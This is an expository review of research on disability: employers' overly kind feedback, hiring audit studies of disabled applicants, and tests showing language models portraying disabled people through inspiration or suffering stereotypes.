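Some people endorse it openly. The questionnaire that Beaton and colleagues gave to 266 Canadian students included several statements about feedback:

- A good employer gives a disabled employee more positive feedback than a nondisabled one, as encouragement.
- It is important to congratulate disabled employees on completing a task, whatever its quality.
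- A good employer protects disabled employees from negative feedback.
- People should take care not to hurt disabled employees, because they have had a hard life.

The last statement uses the suffering narrative as a reason to withhold criticism. All four statements sound benevolent, but they belong to misplaced authority rather than misplaced benevolence. Misplaced authority was associated with judging a disabled applicant less competent, and misplaced benevolence with judging him warmer. Neither attitude was related to his ratings among the 28 students who believed the job was in a sheltered workplace, which employs only disabled people.

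Students who later assessed the applicant for the ordinary workplace had an average misplaced authority score of 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is on the side of disagreement, so it would be wrong to conclude that most of the students wanted to shield disabled employees from criticism. It is also easier to endorse a statement in a survey than to decide what to tell a colleague whose report is late and full of mistakes.

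Managers may also say nothing. AskEARN's *Performance Management*, a guide for American employers, warns that managers too often fail to give disabled employees ongoing feedback. It suggests that these managers worry about raising a sensitive subject or breaking disability law, or feel less comfortable with disabled staff. The employee may not be able to tell whether a manager is silent out of kindness or fear of a lawsuit.

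### What disabled staff report

If managers regularly softened their criticism of disabled employees, those employees might notice that they don't know what their managers think of their work. *Disability, Job Satisfaction, and Workplace Accommodations* (van der Meulen Rodgers, Schur and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 993 employees of a large American health system, 228 of whom had a disability. Disabled employees were less likely than non-disabled employees to say that they knew how satisfied their manager was with their performance, and less likely to feel that their manager recognized their potential.

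But employees who had disclosed a disability described their relationships with managers in terms closer to those of nondisabled staff. If the norm to be kind explained the uncertainty, these employees should be the most uncertain, because a manager can only be kind about a disability she knows of. People with considerate managers may be more willing to disclose, which would hide some of the effect. Still, vague or inflated praise is not the obvious explanation for the gap.

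The disabled employees also did not seem to feel excessively admired. They scored 0.309 on an index of support from their organization, compared with 0.403 for other employees, and the index included whether the employer took pride in their accomplishments. In follow-up interviews, one woman recalled coworkers deliberately testing whether her disability was "real", and people with that suspicion are unlikely to call a colleague inspiring.

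These accounts come from nurses, aides, technicians, administrators and other health workers. None of the disabled respondents was a physician, and doctors or professors might have a different experience. Their success in a profession with high entry requirements could attract more astonished praise, but the survey cannot show whether it does.

### What inflated feedback costs

An employee who does not hear about a mistake may repeat it. Kluger and DeNisi report in *Feedback Interventions* that telling people about their performance improves it on average, but that the effects vary widely. A disabled employee whose manager withholds criticism therefore probably loses something, though not every missed comment would have helped. None of the experiments on the norm to be kind followed the recipients to see whether their later work suffered, so they don't show how large this loss is.

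Inflated praise also stops being informative. Suppose half of Ines Duarte's first drafts contain an error worth fixing, and she shows them to two managers, one candid and one kind.

| Manager | Praises, of 100 sound drafts | Praises, of 100 flawed drafts | Chance that a praised draft is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90 | 20 | 90 / 110 = 82% |
| Kind | 95 | 85 | 95 / 180 = 53% |

Before hearing from either manager, Ines knows that a draft has a 50 percent chance of being sound. Praise from the candid manager raises that to 82 percent, while praise from the kind manager raises it to only 53 percent. Even when her draft is good, the kind manager's praise tells her little, because she can't tell which compliments she earned. This follows from the arithmetic whenever someone praises good and bad work almost equally often, but the experiments do not show how often real managers do so.

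The third problem is that an employee with years of pleasant reviews may learn what her manager really expects of her only when someone else gets the promotion. The 1999 videotape experiment comes closest to measuring this, because the raters' appraisals of finished work did not reveal their lower expectations or their different recommendations about training. A disabled worker in that position would have received an accurate rating and still been misled about her prospects.

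Dismissal is harder to connect with feedback. CCRW's *Unpacking Performance Discrimination and Poor Performance* (2023), a guide for Canadian employers, quotes Mitra and Kruse's finding that disabled workers are more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. Prejudice, poor health, insecure contracts and a lack of suitable equipment could all contribute, and the finding does not show that the workers had received misleading praise. *Disability at Work and the Performance Paradox* examined 72 arbitration cases and found disputes over absence, disciplinary history, conflict with colleagues and the work itself. Records like these could show whether an employer had raised a problem before punishing someone for it. If an employer gave a worker glowing reviews and then dismissed them for long-standing poor performance, either the reviews or the reason for the dismissal was false.

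## Does a favorable impression lead to a job offer?

A favorable impression of a disabled applicant's character often does little to improve their chances of getting the job. In *Making Those Who Cannot See Look Best*, Wang, Barron and Hebl (2010) asked 249 American human resource managers to rate four invented college seniors for an entry-level management job. Three of the résumés served only to disguise the study's purpose. For some managers, the fourth résumé listed work at a "Division of Blind Services" and membership in a "National Blind Student Association". Others read the same résumé with "Human Services" and "National Student Association" instead.

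Managers who believed the applicant was blind rated the applicant higher on conscientiousness (by 0.41 standard deviations), agreeableness (0.45), extraversion (0.36) and openness to experience (0.48) than managers who rated the sighted applicant. They did not rate the blind applicant as significantly more hireable, even though personality traits like these help predict how well people do their jobs.

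The comparison is weaker than one would expect from a sample of 249, because it depends on who noticed the blindness. Managers reported what they had noticed on a checklist at the end, and the published statistics imply that only about 35 of the roughly 130 who received the blind applicant's résumé had noticed he was blind. Those 35 may have been more careful readers, or already more sympathetic to blind people. The group is also too small to rule out a difference in hireability. The formula used for the other effect sizes gives a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, and the true difference could be zero or as large as the differences in personality ratings.

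The layout of the résumé had a clearer effect. Half of the managers saw a version with bold headings and indents, and half saw a plain-text version modeled on a résumé that a blind student had made without sighted help. Formatting raised hireability by 0.45 standard deviations for the sighted applicant and 0.59 for the blind one. A blind applicant could therefore lose more from an unformatted résumé than she gains from seeming conscientious.

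Bell and Klein (2001), in *Effects of Disability, Gender, and Level of Supervision on Ratings*, found a similar split without relying on who noticed the disability. They gave 98 students and 88 employees of manufacturing firms an application and a recommendation letter for a 23-year-old business graduate. The letters differed in one sentence, which mentioned paraplegia, epilepsy, a past bout of depression, or a leg broken in a car accident. Raters thought the applicant with paraplegia was more active, which included being hardworking, than the applicant with the broken leg (7.33 against 6.33), and more powerful (6.13 against 5.33). Bell and Klein report no such effect on judged competence, hiring recommendations or starting salary.

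Their correlations suggest why the better impression was worth so little. Hiring recommendations (R) correlated at 0.90 with competence (C) but only at 0.58 with activity (A), and competence and activity correlated at 0.62. From these figures one can estimate how much activity adds when competence stays the same:

(0.58 − 0.90 × 0.62) / (1 − 0.62²) = 0.04

If two applicants seemed equally competent but one seemed a full standard deviation more active, that applicant could expect a recommendation only 0.04 standard deviations higher. Raters apparently recommended applicants they thought competent, and seeming active helped only as far as it made an applicant seem competent. The calculation somewhat exaggerates how much more competence mattered, because raters used the competence scale to judge how qualified the applicant was for the position, which is almost the same as judging whether to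 hire them.

Bell and Klein consider two explanations for the high ratings. Raters may have followed a norm to be kind, or they may have suspected themselves of prejudice and overcorrected. Raters favored men for a supervisor's job and women for a sales job only when the applicants were disabled. Perhaps they were so focused on avoiding prejudice about disability that they overlooked their gender bias, but Bell and Klein noticed this pattern only after seeing the data.

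### Kind ratings and missing replies

Opinions and decisions differ more when real employers have to act. *Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, 2025) reviews 69 experiments from 1972 to early 2025. Some were audit studies, in which researchers send matched applications to employers who don't know they are in an experiment. Most of the others were vignette studies or similar experiments, in which people who know they are taking part assess an invented applicant.

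All 14 audits involving wheelchair users found a significant gap in callbacks, which are positive replies such as an invitation to an interview. Thirteen tested human employers, and one, by Glazko and colleagues (2024), tested a language model. In nine of the 14, the nondisabled applicant was at least one and a half times as likely to get a callback. British employers hiring secretaries in 1990 replied to 45 percent of nondisabled applicants and 29 percent of wheelchair users.

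The other experiments on visible impairments had quite different results. Ten found no significant difference, four found higher ratings for the disabled applicant, and five found lower ones. In one of the ten, raters thought wheelchair users applying to be fitness trainers were warmer than other applicants and just as competent.

Schwitter and colleagues suspect that participants guess what the research is about and give answers that make themselves look good. Results for mental illness support this. Participants mostly rated applicants with psychiatric conditions lower than others, which would make sense if they feel less pressure to be kind to someone with schizophrenia than to someone in a wheelchair. Participants also have nothing to lose by being generous, unlike the students in the experiment by Colella, DeNisi and Varma, whose reward depended on a partner.

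The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Supporting employers to recruit disabled people and people with health conditions* (2026) draws on only 15 studies of at least moderate quality. The strongest evidence in the review is that interventions can improve employers' knowledge, attitudes and stated intention to hire. There is limited evidence that employers then recruit more disabled people.

A callback does not always lead to a job offer, but few audits measure offers, because that usually requires someone to appear in person. In the earliest one, from 1973, a young man visited factories and told each one that he had spent the past nine months either traveling or in a mental hospital. He got four offers as a traveler and two as a former patient, too few to support a firm conclusion. In a more recent American audit of retail jobs by Bendick, the gap was 32 percent for callbacks and 25 percent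 for offers. If that is typical, most of the disadvantage arises before anyone meets the applicant.

### Applications for 6,016 accounting jobs

Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2015), in *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, ran one of the largest audits. In the summer of 2013, they sent invented applications for 6,016 accounting jobs advertised in the United States. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and a third mentioned no disability. They chose accounting because neither condition should limit how well someone does the work. Every letter mentioned volunteering for a disability organization, so an interest in disability could not explain any difference in employers' responses. The letters that disclosed a disability also said that it "does not interfere with my ability to perform the skills needed".

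Employers showed interest in 6.58 percent of the nondisabled applicants and 4.87 percent of the disabled ones. The headline figure of 26 percent is the relative gap between these rates:

(6.58 − 4.87) / 6.58 = 1.71 / 6.58 = 26%

About 130 of 2,000 nondisabled applicants and 195 of 4,000 disabled applicants got a favorable response. A disabled applicant would have to send about 21 applications for each favorable response, and a nondisabled applicant about 15.

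"Interest" included requests for more documents and suggestions to apply for a different post. For invitations to an interview alone, the gap was 0.28 percentage points, or 11 percent, and could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that employers responded less to disabled applicants, but it doesn't reliably show how many interviews those applicants lost. Many employers may never have read the cover letter and so missed the disclosure, which is why Ameri and colleagues regard their gap as a lower bound.

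By contrast, a later experiment covering 12,032 advertised jobs for software developers and data-entry clerks found no gap in employers' interest in either occupation. Its cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a hearing impairment, post-traumatic stress disorder or no disability. One suggestion is that technology evens out opportunities in some professions. That may be part of the explanation, but accountants also work at computers, so technology alone doesn't explain why disabled accountants fared worse. Perhaps employers were short of developers, or fewer employers read the letters.

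This result also qualifies the unanimous findings of the 14 wheelchair audits, which do not include it. Schwitter and colleagues did not assess publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer studies that find an effect. Their count is strong evidence that discrimination against wheelchair users is common, but studies that found equal treatment may be underrepresented.

### How a small doubt becomes a large gap

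Employers' opinions may differ from raters' opinions less than the callback rates suggest. Suppose an employer forms an overall impression of each applicant and calls back those above some threshold. If these impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for disabled and nondisabled applicants, we can estimate the average difference in impression between the two groups from their callback rates.

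| Audit | Replies, not disabled | Replies, disabled | Relative gap | Implied difference in impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants, United States | 6.58% | 4.87% | 26% | 0.15 standard deviations |
| Secretaries, United Kingdom | 45% | 29% | 36% | 0.43 standard deviations |

When employers reply to only one applicant in 15, a slight doubt puts many good candidates below the cutoff for a reply. An average difference of just 0.15 standard deviations in employers' assessments is enough to produce the accounting gap. Half of the non-audit experiments in Schwitter and colleagues' review had no more than about 180 participants. A study that splits 180 people into two groups will usually miss any difference much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. A vignette study can therefore find "no significant difference" even when the doubt is large enough to reduce replies by a quarter.

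This can't be the whole explanation. A typical vignette study would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one implied for the British secretaries, and small samples don't explain why four studies found higher ratings for disabled applicants. The explanation also assumes a bell curve, but the accounting figures would look the same if three-quarters of employers were fair and the rest rejected every application that mentioned a disability.

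Ameri and colleagues report that a 2008 meta-analysis by Ren, Paetzold and Colella found negative effects of disability on both performance expectations and hiring decisions. The mostly neutral results of vignette studies on visible impairments don't necessarily contradict this. A meta-analysis pools many small experiments, so it can detect a small effect that most of them miss. The pooled effect for "disability" may also include the harsher ratings of people with mental illness.

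### Why a better record did not help

In the accounting experiment, half of the invented applicants were recent college graduates, and half were certified accountants with six years of experience and an excellent record. The disability gap was 0.86 percentage points for the recent graduates and 2.57 points (34 percent in relative terms) for the experienced applicants.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if employers discriminated only because they lacked information. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer can't tell how good an applicant is and relies on beliefs about the applicant's group instead. Six successful years as an accountant should reduce the need to guess. If employers judged applicants on their work, a longer record should also have given them more to consider besides the disability.

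A British audit by Antinyan and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly. Some of its applications included a positive reference from a previous employer, along with better education and technical skills. Schwitter and colleagues report that these additions widened the callback gap. Perhaps employers discount praise for disabled workers because they assume the referee was being nice. If so, the norm of being kind to disabled people would hurt even those who had earned their references. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

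Ameri and colleagues suggest two other explanations for their result. Employers may have read the experienced applicants' letters more carefully and so noticed more of the disabilities. They may also have seen more risk in a disabled applicant who would cost more and carry more responsibility.

The pattern also isn't universal. In a French audit from 1992, highly qualified applicants without a disability were 1.78 times as likely to get a positive response as equally qualified paraplegic applicants. Among modestly qualified applicants, the ratio was 3.2. A Belgian audit also found a smaller gap among better-educated applicants. Qualifications seem to narrow the gap in some labor markets but not in others, so it would be wrong to tell Ines Duarte that her six years of experience will count against her.

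### How well do disabled employees perform?

A callback gap would be easier to defend if disabled people did their jobs less well. *Comparing workplace outcomes between disabled and non-disabled employees* (Zhou, Upadhyay and Viswesvaran, 2026) pooled 50 studies covering more than 5.7 million workers. Disabled employees reported similar job demands to non-disabled employees and about as much support from supervisors and coworkers, but they earned significantly less, perceived more discrimination and had more unmet needs for workplace adjustments.

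The finding on performance is less clear. In announcing the study for the University of Illinois Springfield, Wood writes that disabled employees "perform at levels comparable to non-disabled employees", but also quotes Upadhyay as saying that the researchers observed "a moderate gap in task performance". The announcement gives no figure for the gap. These are different results, and a manager could use either phrase to justify a decision.

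Even if nondisabled employees performed moderately better on average, that would be weak evidence about any one applicant. Researchers often call a difference of half a standard deviation moderate. If the gap were that large and performance followed a bell curve, the disabled employee would still perform better in about 36 of 100 random pairs of one disabled and one nondisabled employee. An employer who can look at six years of an applicant's work can judge the applicant much better from that work than from a group average.

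The pooled figures also describe people who already have jobs. If employers hold disabled applicants to a higher standard, those they hire should be unusually good, and their performance would overstate how well disabled applicants as a whole would perform. Where supervisors rate performance, they may be too generous or too harsh.

Data on pay provide indirect evidence. *Disability and labor market outcomes*, an overview from IZA World of Labor, notes that disability may affect both productivity and the work people want, so a difference in outcomes isn't necessarily due to discrimination. *Why Do Workers with Disabilities Earn Less?* addresses productivity by matching American survey data from 2008 to 2014 with the requirements of each occupation. These requirements explain only part of the lower pay. The rest affects employees whose impairments should not limit their productivity, although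 people with hearing impairments seem to lose little or no pay.

### Costs, expectations and discomfort

Employers who ignore a disabled applicant may worry about the cost of adjustments, such as a ramp or special software. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab describes a survey of 1,265 people with physical disabilities, in which 96 percent said they had needed at least one accommodation at work after becoming disabled. But nearly half of job modifications cost nothing, and the median cost of the others is $300, according to US Department of Labor figures that AbilityLab cites.

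An employer who doesn't know these figures may still imagine an expensive renovation, so low costs do not rule out fear of costs. The accounting experiment is more informative:

- The gap was 1.78 points for applicants with a spinal cord injury and 1.64 points for those with Asperger's syndrome, who would not need a ramp.
- A ramp costs the same for a novice as for an experienced accountant, but the gap was three times as large for the experienced ones.
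- Small employers in states that require them to make adjustments behaved much like small employers elsewhere.

Together these make it unlikely that cost explains most of the gap. They don't rule it out, because employers could have had different but similarly large worries about the two applicants, such as stairs for one and awkward client meetings for the other.

Expected productivity is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The cover letters said that the disability did not interfere with the work, but a skeptical employer might not believe that, and the sentence could even have caused the doubt. This explanation also overlaps with stereotyping, because an employer who wrongly thinks that wheelchair users are slow will expect less of them. A low expectation is prejudice rather than a reasonable forecast if the employer would keep it despite good evidence, and the results for experienced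 accountants suggest that many employers would.

Discomfort is another possible explanation. Ameri and colleagues cite surveys in which 32 percent of employers called "discomfort and unfamiliarity" a challenge in hiring disabled people, and 47 percent said that coworkers' attitudes are a reason employers don't hire them. People tend to understate such attitudes. The accounting gap was also largest among private firms with fewer than 15 employees, and there was none among publicly traded companies. In a small firm, the owner may read the applications herself and will have to work beside whoever she hires. But firms this small also fall outside the Americans with Disabilities Act, have no personnel department and are less able to handle unexpected problems, so their larger gap has several possible explanations.

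If employers mainly feared their customers' reactions, the gap should grow with customer contact. In a British audit by Stone and Wright, it did for applicants with facial disfigurements but not for wheelchair users. Most other experiments in the review that varied contact found that it had no effect, although Louvet's 2007 study found lower ratings of disabled applicants for jobs with a lot of communication.

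For the accountants, a general reluctance to hire disabled people fits the results better than concern about the cost of accommodations such as ramps. It does not fit the results for the developers and data-entry clerks, whose employers showed no such reluctance. Ameri and colleagues do not attribute the gap they found to discrimination, because they could not observe the employers' concerns.

### What a missing reply cannot reveal

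Researchers cannot tell from a callback gap whether a suffering or inspiration narrative caused it. If four employers don't reply to Ines's application, the researcher records the same result four times, even if their reasons differ. One employer may think her life must be very hard and not want to add to her burdens. Another may find her inspiring and be sure that someone else will hire her. The third may worry about the stairs at the office, and the fourth may doubt that she can inspect a bridge.

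The applications contained no story of misery or courage. The accountants' letters disclosed a disability in a sentence about volunteering and then reassured the reader. Employers would have had to imagine such a story themselves, and the researchers had no way of knowing whether they did.

Researchers in Norway and Denmark interviewed some of the employers from earlier audits. Interviews can bring out worries that a reply rate doesn't show, but an employer who ignored a wheelchair user's application has good reason to remember a respectable motive. Some vignette studies measure what people think of an applicant's character, but their participants don't make real hiring decisions.

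To isolate the effect of the narrative, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the disability and the work record the same. They could send employers one of three references for Ines, all with the same page about her bridges. One would mention the wheelchair in passing, another would add a paragraph about how much she has suffered, and the third would add a paragraph about how she inspires the office. If either longer letter drew fewer replies than the plain one, and a neutral paragraph of the same length did not, that would suggest the narrative hurts her chances. The main obstacle is sample size. If about 5 percent of employers reply to the plain letter, researchers would need roughly 4,300 applications with each version to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 3.75 percent.

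## Do language models describe disabled people in the same two ways?

Language models largely do describe disabled people as either inspiring or suffering, judging by tests of models released up to 2025. When researchers asked models to write as a disabled person, the models produced proud, upbeat posts about strength and inclusion. Real disabled people on Reddit expressed far more anger and pain than the models did, and wrote more about jobs. When models filled in a questionnaire as a disabled person, they gave that person lower pay and less satisfaction with life.

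### How training could pass the narratives on

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. If news stories and charity appeals often use "tragic" or "inspiring" near "wheelchair", the model becomes more likely to use those words when a wheelchair is mentioned. In the second, people compare answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people prefer.

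The second stage could lead a model to replace pity with praise. Suppose a rater compares two descriptions of Ines Duarte, the invented bridge engineer. One admires her courage, and the other mentions two errors in her calculations. The rater may prefer the first, because people seem most inclined to be kind to a disabled person when they have nothing at stake, and the rater will never meet Ines or drive over her bridge.

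Even a slight preference for the kinder description could have a large effect. In one common form of this training, the ideal result follows this formula:

New odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

The old and new odds are the number of kind descriptions the model produces for each candid one. A smaller value of the setting β lets the model move further from its earlier behavior. Suppose the model at first produces both descriptions equally often, and 60 of 100 raters prefer the kind one, so the preference odds are 60/40 = 1.5. If β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model would then give the kind description about 98 percent of the time, although 40 percent of the raters preferred the candid one.

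Researchers have measured negative associations in early models and more positive writing in later ones, but they have only inferred the causes. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) write that the positive tone "likely" comes from human feedback and safety measures, and that the remaining negative associations "probably" come from the web. They add that companies rarely disclose how their safety measures work.

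In separate tests described by Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, Johannes Eichstaedt, Aadesh Salecha and other researchers gave models personality questionnaires. The models' answers leaned toward what people like to hear. Human respondents do this too, so models could have learned this tendency from text alone. Researchers could separate the effects of the two training stages by giving one model the same prompts about disabled people before and after the second stage. Bombieri and colleagues did not make that comparison.

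### From negative words to uplifting stories

Early studies measured associations with single words. Hutchinson and colleagues in 2020 and Venkit and colleagues in 2022 changed the words in otherwise similar sentences and compared how language software, including BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), scored them. According to Bombieri and colleagues, sentences with disability words got more negative or more "toxic" scores. A bad score for the word "deaf" is very different from a story about a deaf person's tragic life, but a model could build such a story from that kind of association.

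Pity is easier to recognize in conversation. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example from research by Smith and colleagues. A user wrote "I'm an autistic dad," and the model replied "I'm sorry to hear that."

In 2024 Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally wrote more positively about disability than earlier models had, and warned that this could become inspiration porn. But in 2025 Panda and colleagues reported that models used a more negative tone and made more factual errors when a question mentioned a disability than when it was neutral.

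Disabled people had already noticed the inspiration narrative in chatbot answers. In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled participants talked with a chatbot. Each group started with three of six prompts, such as requests for a story about a person with disabilities doing their job or going on an adventure. Participants rarely called the answers blatantly offensive, but they objected to subtler stereotypes they knew from the media and their own lives, including inspiration porn and "able-bodied saviors", nondisabled characters who come to the rescue.

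The same chatbot also produced the suffering narrative. *Common Sense or Ableism?* (Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) lists sadness, loneliness and a desire to be "fixed" among the themes that Gadiraju and colleagues found in their study. However, Gadiraju and colleagues had chosen prompts that led to "rich, disability-focused responses", and a story usually needs an obstacle. Without matching stories about nondisabled people, it is hard to tell how much of the sadness and rescuing came from the chatbot's associations with disability and how much from ordinary storytelling.

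### Posts by real and invented disabled people

Bombieri and colleagues made a larger comparison using three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B). They told each model to imagine being a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or simply "a disability", and to introduce themselves in a social media post. The post also had to do one of six things, such as share the day's emotions or ask the community a question. Each model answered each of the 36 resulting prompts ten times, which produced 360 posts per model and 1,080 in all.

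For comparison, the models wrote another 1,080 posts as "a person", with no mention of disability. Five of the six activities were the same. In the sixth, the disabled personas shared experiences related to "your disability", and the others shared those related to "your status".

The real posts came from six Reddit forums, one for disability in general and one for each of the five conditions. Bombieri and colleagues used Mixtral to pick out first-person posts by people who said they were disabled, then checked a sample by hand and kept about 1,250. They used one program to label every post positive or negative and another to look for signs of depression.

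| Author | Posts | Positive | Signs of moderate or severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as a disabled person | 360 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as a disabled person | 360 | 96.4% | 4.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B as a disabled person | 360 | between the other two | 0.3% |
| Disabled Reddit users | about 1,250 | 47% | 47% |

The remaining 53 percent of Reddit posts were almost all negative. Each model wrote 60 of its posts as a person with depression, but the program found no sign of depression in any of GPT-4o-mini's.

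The program weighs pleasant words against unpleasant ones, so it can label a post about hardship positive if the ending is cheerful. One of Mixtral's posts describes days when getting out of bed is hard and sadness comes without warning, then moves on to self-care, the strength of the human spirit and an assurance to readers that they are not alone. Bombieri and colleagues see a recurring plot of challenge, growth and acceptance in the disabled personas' posts. That plot is largely missing from posts by "a person", which mostly describe a pleasant day with a hike or homemade pasta.

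Nearly all the posts by "a person" were positive too, so the models' positive tone is not specific to disability. Comparing the models with Reddit alone would wrongly suggest that it is.

### Which words set the posts apart

To find out what was specific to disability, Bombieri and colleagues used a method called Fightin' Words, which identifies words that are unusually common in one set of texts compared with another. In simplified form, it gives each word this score:

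z = ln(odds of the word in set A / odds of the word in set B) / √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the number of times the word occurs in each set. The full method also adjusts the counts so that rare words do not get extreme scores. Suppose "grateful" occurs 90 times in one set and 30 times in another of the same length. The score is ln(3) / √(1/90 + 1/30), or about 5.2. If it occurs three times in one set and once in the other, the ratio is the same but the score is about 0.95. A high score therefore means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be small. Bombieri and colleagues counted scores above 1.96 as significant.

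Their tables list only words that a standard dictionary links to an emotion. Combining two of the comparisons helps separate how the models write about disability from how they write about everyone. In the table below, a positive score means the word was more typical of the disabled personas, and a negative score means it was more typical of the other group.

| Word | Compared with disabled Reddit users | Compared with "a person" |
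|---|---|---|
| proud | 8.21 | 5.94 |
| victory | 4.59 | 3.03 |
| strength | 4.48 | 3.20 |
| determined | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| excited | 9.64 | −7.19 |
| inspire | 4.44 | −4.15 |
| inspiration | 3.23 | −4.66 |
| career | −2.40 | −2.32 |
| job | −10.22 | not significant |

"Proud", "victory", "strength" and "determined" pass both tests, which is good evidence that the models told a story of triumph when the prompt mentioned a disability. "Inspire" and "inspiration" do not pass both, because the models used them even more when writing as "a person". Bombieri and colleagues cite "inspire" as a sign of the inspiration narrative, but their second comparison suggests that the word is part of the models' general style.

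The two highest scores against Reddit, for "share" (19.06) and "community" (17.06), may simply come from the wording of the prompts, which asked for posts "sharing" things or asking "the community" a question.

Words about struggle also distinguished the disabled personas from "a person", with "struggle" scoring 4.72 and "battle" 3.49. All three models used a larger share of sad words and a smaller share of joyful ones for the disabled personas. This resembles the supercrip story, which depends on a misfortune for the hero to overcome. The pattern is not unique to disability. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky found in 2023 that language models tended to describe Black women with words like "strength" and "resilience".

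### The missing jobs

"Job" scored highest among the listed words that distinguished posts by real disabled people from the models' imitations. "Money", "quit", "unemployed" and "career" were also more typical of the real posts. Many of these people were probably writing about work they had lost or could not get, so the word is not a sign of professional success. The models wrote about inclusion and pride instead of work.

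The text for "a person" contained words such as "profession" (3.74), "productivity" (3.39) and "career" (2.32) more often than the text for the disabled personas. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models associate careers with nondisabled people, which would be a form of displacement.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the triumphant tone. The researchers used the prompt about "your status" only for "a person", and a model could easily take it to mean professional status. "Status" was also among the distinctive words, while "job" did not differ significantly between the two groups. A score of 2.32 is weak evidence too, because the researchers tested so many words that some would pass 1.96 by chance. The researchers write in one sentence that the models wrote more about work when posing as disabled people, but this contradicts the paper's word lists and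 conclusion and is presumably a slip.

A stronger test would give every persona the same prompt, such as "describe your week", and count the sentences about work. Each model could write as a wheelchair user, a nondisabled person and someone whose abilities are not specified.

### Is Reddit a fair comparison?

Reddit posts are a poor measure of how disabled people feel in general. People often go to a forum because something has gone wrong, and they have less reason to post after an uneventful week. Bombieri and colleagues reply that the forums are not meant for venting. That matches the forums' stated purpose, but people may still post there more after losing a job than after an ordinary day.

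The depression forum is less of a problem than it seems. It supplied 204 of the Reddit posts, about 16 percent, and a similar share of the models' posts, one in six, was by a persona with depression. Even if all 204 were negative, about 44 percent of the other Reddit posts would still be negative, compared with below 4 percent of the models' posts.

The two sets of posts also had different purposes. The models had to introduce themselves, and people usually try to make a good impression in an introduction. The Reddit users could ask for advice about a doctor or complain about a landlord. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that the way researchers ask for a persona can substantially change the portrayal and the stereotypes in it. The models might have written gloomier posts if they had been told to ask for help after a bad day.

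Bombieri and colleagues had no Reddit posts by nondisabled people for comparison, because such people rarely mention that they are nondisabled. It is unclear how much of the negativity is due to disability and how much to Reddit. The researchers still take the posts as a worrying picture of disabled people's lives. This interpretation comes close to the suffering narrative and fits badly with Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews on the disability paradox. A realistic set of invented posts would include misery, contentment and a fair number of mundane posts.

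### The same personas on a questionnaire

Models can give a bleaker picture of disabled people when they choose from a list of answers. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025) had four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) answer 13 questions as a person living in the United States. The researchers ran the questions 200 times with no further description and 200 times with the added sentence "You are a person with a disability".

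Without the added sentence, the typical result was a white professional in their early thirties with a full-time job, a degree and a life satisfaction of about 8 out of 10. None of these people had a disability. This supports treating "a person" in the Reddit study as nondisabled, at least for GPT-4o-mini, which both studies used.

The disabled personas had less education, earned less in most of the models, and often worked fewer hours or not at all. They were more likely to work in education or health care, and only they were ever divorced. Their life satisfaction was lower in every model.

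Some of this may be realistic, since disabled Americans earn less on average. Bombieri and Rospocher compared the disabled personas with census figures only for age, sex and ethnicity, so they cannot say whether the models exaggerated the differences in pay and education. The models did get sex wrong, making almost all the disabled personas female, while the census shows roughly equal numbers of disabled men and women.

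Gemma 3 probably exaggerated unhappiness too. The average satisfaction it gave was 7.4 for a person with no further description and 4.3 for a disabled person, a gap of almost a third of the scale. In Oswald and Powdthavee's British data, the gap between nondisabled people and severely disabled people, all of them unable to work, was about a fifth of the scale. The comparison is rough because the countries and questions differ, but one would expect a smaller gap for disabled people in general than for severely disabled people.

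GPT-4o-mini wrote triumphant social media posts for disabled personas in one study and gave them lower life satisfaction in the other. Perhaps this is because a social media post calls for optimism in a way that a form does not. A test that uses only one format could easily miss either the suffering narrative or the inspiration narrative.

The habit of treating people as nondisabled unless told otherwise also affects how researchers test models. Halevy and colleagues examined 900 questions from three popular tests of common sense. In about 15 percent, at least one annotator with autism, long COVID or impaired vision thought the official answer depended on the person being nondisabled. For example, one question asks what a light breakfast before work would avoid. The official answer is a full stomach, but someone with long COVID might be more concerned about indigestion. The annotators often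 disagreed, so the figure would be lower if a question counted only when all of them agreed.

### Autistic characters who need help

Other studies have found that language models describe disabled people as dependent, which is closer to pity than to inspiration. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to play four college students with a group assignment. They ran the simulation 120 times, and each student was autistic in a quarter of the runs. After each conversation, the model answered interview questions in character.

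When the researchers asked, without mentioning autism, whether there had been difficulties with the other student, the non-autistic characters said yes 58 percent of the time if that student was autistic and 43 percent if not. In 77 percent of their answers, they said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism. The autistic characters rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10 and were often grateful for it. The model wrote that patience and support are "often necessary" with autistic people, and that one autistic student's attention to detail could slow decisions.

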